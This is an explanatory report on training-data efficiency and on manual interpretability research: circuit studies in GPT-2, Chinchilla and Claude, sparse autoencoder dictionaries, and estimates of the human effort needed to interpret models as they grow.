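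Stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes a model less likely to fit such details. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as model size increased, toward an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

Combining several models worked even better. Kim and colleagues trained separate models with 300 million parameters on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models brought the loss below the limit of 3.43. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models was 3.34, or 3.27 after adjusting the settings.

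The researchers estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these techniques. They also trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight models, and it kept 83% of the improvement. In a test with mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a standard model trained on 73 billion.

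If the fivefold saving held for frontier models, it would offset about 20 months of dataset growth at 2.7 times a year. The researchers' projections suggest that the saving persists with more text, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dataset is 165,000 times as large as the one in their main experiment.

### Synthetic data as a supply

Models can easily produce enough text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion words (nearly 50 trillion tokens) a year. That is more than any developer has confirmed using to train a model. But a model's output may contain little that it did not already learn from human text.

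When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones, the text became more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite several such results, along with others showing that mixing human and synthetic text reduces the damage. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that nobody can reliably check the quality of synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language.

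DeepSeek's training of V4 shows this difference between uncontrolled and deliberate use. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, the company filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of V4's web data, but distilled its own specialist models into V4 in a later stage of training. The company did not name its datasets, so the synthetic share of the 33 trillion tokens is unknown.

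Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers. A model writes many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, software tests them, and the developer trains the model to favour the successful ones. This method needs very little human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 using tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens, at least ten thousand times as many.

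For this reason Epoch AI expects compute to keep growing until 2030 even if human text runs out first. It is less sure how far the method extends to subjects where answers are hard to check. Developers can use a second model to judge the answers, but its mistakes then become part of the training. Synthetic data also takes more compute per token than scraped text, because a model has to write it and software or another model has to check it.

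## What manual interpretability involves and how long it takes

People who study a model by hand usually try to explain one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, rather than the whole model. They look for the circuit that produces that behaviour, a set of connected internal parts that carry out one identifiable task. With good tools, a practised researcher can work out the outline of a circuit in an hour or two, but for most published circuits nobody has reported how long the work took.

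Manual interpretability is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from around 2015 in which researchers inspected single neurons and wrote down what they saw. In early text networks, they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. A circuit study goes further, because it has to show how several parts work together to produce a behaviour.

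### The steps of a circuit study

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one grammatical task through GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They chose a task narrow enough to define exactly. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A short rule for solving the task is to find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. The team generated sentences like this from 15 templates and checked that the model could complete them. Across 100,000 examples, it gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

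The next step was to find the parts of the model that matter. Each attention block in a transformer consists of several attention heads. For every token, a head weights each earlier token and copies information from the ones it weights most. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

Wang and colleagues switched heads off to find out which ones matter. The simplest method is to set a head's output to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output. They therefore replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammatical information.

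Researchers can also swap activity between two prompts, a method called activation patching. They run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replace one head's output with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the head was carrying information that the task needs. Wang and colleagues developed a more selective version, path patching, which passes the swapped output only to chosen later parts of the model. They used it to work backwards from the answer, finding the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

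They also looked at what each head responds to. Researchers usually study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a head by looking at which earlier tokens it attends to. The heads that most increased the right answer's score put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to.

To test this, they calculated what each head would output given only a single name. In more than 95% of 1,000 samples, that name was among the head's top five output words, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When such a test fails, researchers revise the hypothesis or the choice of parts and repeat the cycle, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

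The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and the copying heads then output "Mary". Two heads work against the correct answer, and the researchers suspect these keep the model from being overconfident. Backup heads copy the name only when the researchers switch off the usual copying heads. They make circuits harder to find, because switching off a part may change little even if the model normally depends on it.

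Finally, Wang and colleagues tested whether the whole circuit did the task as well as the full model, included every part that the model uses for it, and contained nothing else. The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler version, but it failed the hardest tests. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Switching off any one of these blocks except the first did little harm, but switching off all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

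### Which steps need human judgement

Software runs the model, does the calculations and can pick out many of the important parts. People still have to choose the behaviour to study, design the prompts, decide what each part does and judge when the evidence is good enough. They often have to write code as well. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a researcher who wants to find a circuit, evaluate it and use it to change a model has to combine several programs and write new code to connect them.

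The choice of prompts can decide what a study finds, and small details of the text matter too. If Wang and colleagues had averaged a head's output over their original sentences, the average would still have contained the information that one name is repeated, and the test would have missed heads that carry it. When researchers at Google DeepMind studied multiple-choice questions, they had to end each prompt with an opening bracket because the model otherwise spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

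Describing what a part does is more subjective. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six published circuits with 8 to 64 attention heads, which human experts had sorted into two to seven groups. One head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, was labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it reads from the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. In another circuit, several heads did not consistently match their published descriptions.

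Experts can also disagree about the same material. For *DECODE* (2026), three experts reviewed automatically written descriptions of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for one recognisable concept. They judged whether each description was accurate and, if not, what had gone wrong. They disagreed mainly about whether a poor description had missed the text's syntax or its context.

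### Thousands of hours on an image model

The circuits approach grew out of work on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the contest winner of 2014 with roughly 5 million parameters. Some of its neurons respond to curves about 60 pixels in radius, and each of these neurons prefers a different orientation. The researchers give seven kinds of evidence that the neurons really detect curves:

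- Software generates an image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible, and the result contains curves.
- The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle.
- The neuron responds to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
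- The weights that feed into the neuron form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons that use its output detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- A person can set all the weights by hand, following this explanation, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

The last test is the hardest to pass, because any gap in the explanation will show up in the rebuilt neurons. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a hand-made network whose neurons respond much like the originals over a range of sizes and orientations.

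Some of these tests take much more effort for complex concepts. InceptionV1 has a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads from any angle, and making artificial images to test it requires a three-dimensional model of a dog instead of a drawn line.

Other neurons have several meanings. One responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to consider 25 combinations to understand that one connection. Olah and colleagues saw these neurons as a major obstacle to the approach.

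They write that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, which is at least a year of one person's time and possibly several. Much of that time presumably went into developing the methods, work that later researchers did not have to repeat. After all those hours, the team still thought it had only begun to understand a single image model.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

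Most circuit studies use small models. The largest model in Haklay and colleagues' collection has 7 billion parameters, and four of the six circuits come from versions of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

The researchers studied how Chinchilla gives the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. The task needed a large model. When answering by letter, the full model got 68% right, while a 7-billion-parameter version got only 26%, which is close to guessing. The smaller version got 32% when scored on the text of the answer instead. The researchers examined only how Chinchilla turns the answer into a letter, not how it works out the answer, and they used only six subjects in which it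 did particularly well.

Finding the important parts worked well at this size. A transformer's score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from all its heads and feed-forward blocks, apart from a common scaling factor. One run of the model is therefore enough to calculate the direct contribution of every part, however many there are. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one feed-forward block, which makes 5,120 heads and 80 blocks. On average over 128 prompts, 80% of the contributions in favour of the right letter came from 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, less than 1% of the model's heads and blocks.

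The researchers then confirmed that these parts affect the answer. They recorded the activity of all 45 parts on one question and inserted it while the model processed another. In most cases, Chinchilla then gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads into four rough groups by what they read from. The first group reads from the correct letter and copies it to the output. The second reads about equally from all four letters, and the third reads mostly from one particular letter, whether or not it is correct. The fourth reads from the final few tokens and may amplify an answer the model has already reached.

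The results were more mixed when the researchers asked how the copying heads recognise the correct letter. They could compress the numbers these heads use for matching to three dimensions without hurting performance. They hypothesised that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item". The hypothesis held when they changed the punctuation between the answers or removed the introduction to the question. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both the position in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

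Several other things remained unexplained:

- The two parts with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the researchers swapped their activity, and the team had no satisfying explanation.
- The study treated each feed-forward block as a single part. With a width of 8,192, the 13 important blocks contain about 426,000 neurons, which nobody examined one by one.
- The team traced only a few of the earlier parts that supply information to the copying heads, and left most of the circuit undiscovered.

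Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive" but do not say how many hours it took. Their account of who did what gives some idea of the effort. One of the paper's seven authors did most of the experiments. Two others designed the first version of the software, and a fourth had to redesign it extensively before it could handle large models.

The study suggests that the most important parts of a model, at least those that act directly on the output, are not much harder to find in a larger model. Explaining what the parts compute was difficult even for one narrow task.

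### Attribution graphs of single prompts

Researchers can avoid the problem of neurons with several meanings by replacing them with features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of undisclosed size, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a separate network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For any prompt, software can then draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each one influences the others and the output. The software also removes features and connections that contribute little.

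A person has to interpret the graph. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The researchers read text samples that activate each feature, labeled the features, and grouped those with related meanings. The resulting diagram leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

The graph describes the auxiliary network, so the researchers have to test each explanation on the real model. Here, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". They settled on their labels and groups before measuring the results of such tests, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit them.

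According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one to two hours. Follow-up tests can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

These times apply when the method works. Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the proportion is hard to measure precisely. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours of reading graphs, not counting follow-up tests. Failures may take less time if researchers can recognise them early.

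Lindsey and colleagues say that even their most successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head reads from one token rather than another. They also include error terms for everything the auxiliary network gets wrong, which nobody can interpret.

People simplify the graphs further when they label them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) examined 15 hand-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On average, the annotators had sorted 34 features per graph into six or seven groups. The moderately pruned graphs that Patel and colleagues produced have about 585 features, so the hand-made groups contain about 6% as many.

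More people can now do this work because Anthropic released software in May 2025 that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, along with a website where anyone can explore them (Anthropic, 2025). The groups still need labels, and researchers have begun to delegate the labeling to language models.

### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took the opposite approach at OpenAI and trained models to be easier to read from the start. During training, they set nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of their models have 8 layers and a width of 2,048, which would give about 400 million weights by the standard formula. At one in 1,000, about 400,000 of those would be nonzero.

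The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and used software to find the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

They then chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted the circuits by hand. Each circuit took roughly one researcher-day, including the time spent removing unnecessary parts that the software had missed and swapping activity to check the description of each remaining part.

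In the simplest task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, where a part can be as small as one neuron's input or output. Gao and colleagues are confident that they understand the circuit.

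Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is strong evidence for an explanation, and Lieberum and colleagues' explanation did so only partially.

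Gao and colleagues were less certain about the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, and called it only partly interpretable. All three tasks are much simpler than most of what a commercial model does, and the researchers don't expect to interpret frontier models this way. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability. Explaining complex behaviour at the same level of detail would also produce extremely large circuits.

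### The published record of human time

The table compares the main studies. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Study | Model | Parameters | What the researchers explained | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues (2020) | InceptionV1 | About 5 million | Neurons that detect curves and other visual patterns, and their connections | Thousands of hours for the whole project |
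| Wang and colleagues (2022) | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Which of two names comes next | – |
| Lieberum and colleagues (2023) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | How the model gives the letter of a known answer | – ("very labor intensive") |
| Lindsey and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Responses to individual short prompts | 1 to 2 hours per prompt, plus follow-up tests |
| Gao and colleagues (2025) | Sparse transformers | About 400 million, nearly all zero | Three choices in Python code | About one day per circuit |

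Only two of these studies give a time per circuit or prompt, and both times are the researchers' own rough estimates. In a later paper, Patel and colleagues repeat Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Haklay and colleagues, also writing later, say only that circuit analysis has typically taken substantial time and several researchers.

The two estimates cover different work. Gao and colleagues explained their circuits down to individual weights and counted the time spent on tests, while one to two hours with an attribution graph gives an outline of the main steps. The time a person needs therefore depends on how detailed and well tested the explanation has to be, as well as on the model. These studies give too few figures to calculate how that time changes with model size.

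Both estimates also leave out the work of building the tools. Lindsey and colleagues' paper has 27 authors, and they consider their interactive software for exploring graphs one of their most important contributions. Researchers also have to train a new auxiliary network for each model before they can spend an hour or two on a graph.

*DECODE* reports the most precise timings, but for a much smaller task. Its three experts spent 127, 112 and 132 minutes on 138, 167 and 168 labels respectively, or between 40 and 55 seconds per label. All three worked more slowly in the later stages, where they had to decide why a description had failed. They started from descriptions written by software and did not have to find or test circuits.

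## How the human work grows with the model and its data

People who study a model by hand can try to explain every part of it, explain every feature in it, or answer one question about one behaviour. The work each task takes grows for a different reason. The model's shape determines the number of parts. The number of features depends on how finely a researcher divides the model's activity and on how many rare concepts the model has learned. The work needed to answer one question depends mostly on how many parts produce the behaviour, which may be a tiny share of the model. The estimates below count a working year as 2,000 hours.

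### Explaining every neuron

A standard dense transformer has 4 × layers × width feed-forward neurons and about 12 × layers × width² parameters, or 3 × width parameters for every neuron. Doubling the width doubles the neurons but quadruples the parameters. If layers and width grow in the same proportion, the number of neurons grows as the parameter count to the power 2/3, so a model with ten times the parameters has only 4.6 times the neurons.

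If a person needs ten minutes to study one neuron, studying all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 person-years. GPT-3 has 118 times as many parameters, and its 4.7 million neurons would take about 390 person-years, 15 times as long.

Adding experts removes this advantage. According to *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the number of parameters in a layer's routed experts is proportional to N × d × m, where N is the number of experts, d is the length of the list each expert receives, and m is the number of neurons in each expert. Together, these experts have N × m neurons. Ten times as many experts therefore means ten times as many parameters and neurons.

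Some designs, such as Kimi K3's, shorten the list each expert receives. This raises the number of neurons even faster, because each expert needs fewer parameters and the developer can add more experts. If the list is a quarter as long, the model can have four times as many experts, and so four times as many neurons, with roughly the same number of parameters.

With the two shared experts in each layer included, K3 has about 254 million neurons. The table compares it with the two GPT models.

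| Model | Parameters | Neurons | Person-years at ten minutes each | Share that ten people could study in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest) | 1.5 billion | 307,200 | 26 | 39% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 4.7 million | 390 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 254 million | 21,000 | 0.05% |

The ten minutes per neuron is an assumption, but it does not affect the ratios between the models if a neuron takes the same time to study in each.

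The number of attention heads has grown much less than the number of parameters. If all 93 of K3's layers have the 96 heads that Kimi lists, the model has 8,928 heads. That is 1.7 times as many as Chinchilla has, while K3 has 40 times the parameters. At ten minutes each, one person could study all of K3's heads in about nine months. Heads in 69 of the layers may take longer, because those layers keep a running summary of the text, which makes it harder to see which earlier token a head is using.

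A researcher who follows a single token has only about 5.1 million neurons to study, including those in the shared experts. That number grows with the length of the text, because other tokens go to other experts. If the router picked experts at random, 100 tokens would reach about 83% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because tokens from the same text are likely to have more experts in common than random picks would.

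A list of neuron descriptions would leave out how the neurons interact. That information is in the weights, which make up nearly all the parameters, so the work of explaining every connection grows in proportion to the parameter count. At one second per weight, explaining the connections would take 24,000 person-years for GPT-3 and about 390,000 for K3.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

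Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study features instead. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers. The researchers recorded this list halfway through the model and trained the autoencoder to rebuild it in two steps:

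1. **Encoding.** For each feature, the autoencoder multiplies the numbers in the list by a set of weights, adds up the results and a bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. The total is the feature's strength.
2. **Decoding.** Each feature also has a direction, which is a list as long as the original. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, plus a fixed bias.

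Training adjusts the weights, directions and biases to make this quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, f is a feature's strength, d is its direction and |d| is the length of that direction. The first term measures the error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

For example, suppose the list has two numbers, (1.4, 1.4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with a strength of 1.4 each, for a penalty of 2.8λ. One feature with direction (0.7, 0.7) can rebuild it with a strength of 2, for a penalty of about 2λ. Training therefore favours descriptions with few active features. The autoencoder can have far more features than the list has numbers, and researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

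One feature in Sonnet responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Most features do not closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a random set of Sonnet's features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A team that had described every neuron in Sonnet would therefore still have most of the model's features left to explain.

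Checking a feature properly can take much longer than ten minutes. One feature responded to a misspelt variable name in Python code. The researchers tested it on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on a spelling mistake in ordinary English, which did not activate it, and on division by zero, which did. When they forced the feature on, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they strongly suppressed it, the model ignored a real error. Even after these tests, they did not claim that the feature covers every kind of coding error.

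### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The researchers trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of Sonnet. Many features in the larger ones were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

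One person spending ten minutes on each of the 12 million live features in the largest dictionary would need 1,000 years of full-time work. Those features describe a single layer, and the activity rebuilt from them captured at least 65% of the variation in that layer, but not all of it.

Dead features are partly a training problem. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. They also changed the starting weights and added a training term that brings dead features back into use. The roughly 15 million live features would take about 1,240 person-years to interpret by hand.

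When the OpenAI team put the rebuilt lists back into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, cutting compute to a tenth raises the part of the loss above the floor by about half. A person who understood all 16 million features would therefore still miss information the model uses. The team also noted that many features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

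The same researchers compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With the number of active features per token held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is direct evidence that explaining every feature takes more work in larger models, although it does not give a figure for person-years per parameter.

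### Why rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They suspected that the missing concepts were too rare in the training text, and tested this with 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a feature. Rare ones had a feature only in the larger dictionaries, or had none at all.

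In the results, a dictionary had about an even chance of containing a concept if the concept's frequency was close to one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features for the same chance.

Under this rule, the human work grows in proportion to the training data if a model learns every concept that its training text mentions at least 1,000 times. The rarest such concept would make up one in 300 million of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, and one in 33 billion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion. The dictionary would have to be 110 times as large for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the time needed to study it would rise from 25,000 person-years to 2.75 million.

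These totals could be far too high. The threshold of 1,000 mentions is invented, and the rule comes from three dictionaries that are thousands of times smaller than one with 33 billion features. A model may also represent a rare concept by combining common features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. It is also unclear whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the dictionary's, since the two were very similar for Sonnet.

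A larger dictionary adds new concepts and also splits existing ones, so there may be no fixed number of features to find. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. A person using the largest dictionary would have to study eleven features to cover the same subject, though in more detail.

Templeton and colleagues gave no estimate of the total number of features in Sonnet, but thought it might be orders of magnitude more than they had found. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) suggests that a frontier model could need billions or trillions of features, but doesn't show how to arrive at these numbers. At ten minutes per feature, a billion features would take 83,000 person-years, and a trillion would take 83 million.

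### Dictionaries that cover whole models

Later projects mostly covered every layer of smaller models instead of one layer of a large one. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 autoencoders for two versions of its open model Gemma 2, with more than 30 million features in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered all layers of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also included transcoders, which imitate what part of the model computes instead of rebuilding a list of numbers.

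In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released dictionaries for every layer of seven models. The table compares some of these projects and the network used to build the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Model | Year | Layers covered | Features | Person-years at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | One | 12 million live | 1,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | One | 15 million live | 1,240 |
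| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 2024 | All | Over 30 million | Over 2,500 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | All | 30 million | 2,500 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | All 64 | 5.2 million | 440 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, narrow dictionaries | 2026 | All 48 | 1.6 million | 130 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, wide dictionaries | 2026 | All 48 | 6.3 million | 520 |

The last two rows describe the same model, for which the Qwen team trained dictionaries of two sizes, with about 33,000 and 131,000 features per layer. The wider dictionaries contain four times as many features to study. For dense models, the team always used 16 features per unit of width. The total number of features is therefore 16 × layers × width, which is four times the number of neurons in a standard transformer and grows more slowly than the number of parameters. This growth rate comes from the team's choice of dictionary size and is not a measurement of how many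 concepts the models contain.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports faster growth, with 433 interpretable features in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 14,022 in one with 8 billion. That is 32 times as many features for 16 times the parameters. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because the smaller model is from Alibaba's Qwen family and the larger from Meta's Llama family, so they differ in more than size. The larger model's dictionary could also hold only 32,768 features, which limited how many the method could find.

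### Reading the training data

People might also try to read a model's training text to find out what it learned from. The table is based on an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute and an assumed three quarters of a word per token.

| Model | Training text | Working years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins network (2010) | 6.4 million words | 0.2 |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1 billion words | 33 |
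| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 7,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion tokens | 825,000 |

One person could have read the 2010 dataset in about 11 weeks, but 10,000 people would need more than 80 years to read V4-Pro's training text. That text takes 110 times as long to read as GPT-3's, although V4-Pro has only nine times as many parameters.

People therefore read only samples of the data. For common kinds of text, the sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset. A random sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate the share that is computer code, for example, to within about three percentage points, whether the dataset has a million documents or a trillion.

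Samples are much worse at revealing rare material. A person has to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs in one document in a million. At three minutes each, that takes 75 working years. Software can search the whole dataset much faster, but someone has to know what to search for.

Sampling also affects how people name features. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that names based on such examples give false confidence, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

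Templeton and colleagues' results partly support the objection. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of several features. The strongest activations consistently matched the feature's description, but weaker ones often came from related subjects, such as other bridges and tourist attractions for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. A researcher who wants a description that also holds for weak activations has to read more than the top 20 texts, which takes more time per feature.

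### Whether one question gets harder in a larger model

Answering one question does not require explaining every neuron or feature. In all three Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, although the largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest. This number is partly a design choice, because the researchers trained the dictionaries with a penalty that keeps it low. Even so, the work of studying one token does not grow in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

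Kendiukhov is more pessimistic, writing that the complexity of potential circuits "grows exponentially" with scale and that this makes current methods unworkable on frontier models. The review gives no data or source for this.

The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of attention heads. If any set of heads could be a circuit, GPT-2 small's 144 heads allow 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits, or about 10⁴³, and Chinchilla's 5,120 heads allow about 10¹⁵⁴¹. However, nobody searches for circuits by testing every set. Testing each head separately takes 144 runs for GPT-2 small and 5,120 for Chinchilla, and software can do them. Testing every pair of heads, which can reveal backup heads, takes about 10,000 runs for GPT-2 small and 13 million for Chinchilla. The computing needed to test pairs increases greatly, but with the square of the number of heads rather than exponentially.

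The human work depends on how many parts are left to explain after the search. The circuit studies left 26 heads to explain in GPT-2 small and 45 parts in Chinchilla, which has 600 times as many parameters. This comparison is rough because the tasks and selection methods differed, but it shows no sign of exponential growth.

### The comparison of Pythia and Qwen

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) directly tests whether circuits spread over more attention heads as models grow. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

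Pythia and Qwen2.5 use different kinds of attention. An attention head compares a query, which represents the information relevant to the current token, with a key for each earlier token. It then copies information, called values, from the tokens whose keys match best. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of six or seven heads share keys and values to save memory.

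Venkatesh used three tasks. In the first, the model must choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the second, the model sees one random token followed by another, and must predict the second when the first appears again. In the third, it must recall simple facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh switched off heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80% of its performance. If this took only a few heads, the model relies on those heads for most of the task.

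| Model | Heads in total | Choosing the name | Repeating a pattern | Facts known to all three models in the family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

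The number of heads did not rise steadily with model size. Between the two larger Pythia models, parameters increased fivefold, while the number of heads rose from 22 to 28 for repeated patterns and fell from 36 to 4 for facts that each model knew. For repeated patterns, the number differed much more between model families than between these two models. Qwen2.5-7B needed 6 heads, while the much smaller Pythia-1.4B needed 22.

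The choice of test questions also mattered more than size in Pythia. The 6.9-billion-parameter model needed 4 heads for one set of facts and 93 for another, and the most important heads changed too. In Qwen2.5, the most important heads stayed the same. If a circuit changes with the difficulty of the question, a researcher may have to explain it again for each kind of input, which adds work even in a small model.

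These results are good evidence against the idea that every circuit spreads out steeply as a model grows, at least up to 7 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence that the attention design is the cause, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, training methods and the software that splits text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would need models that differ only in attention.

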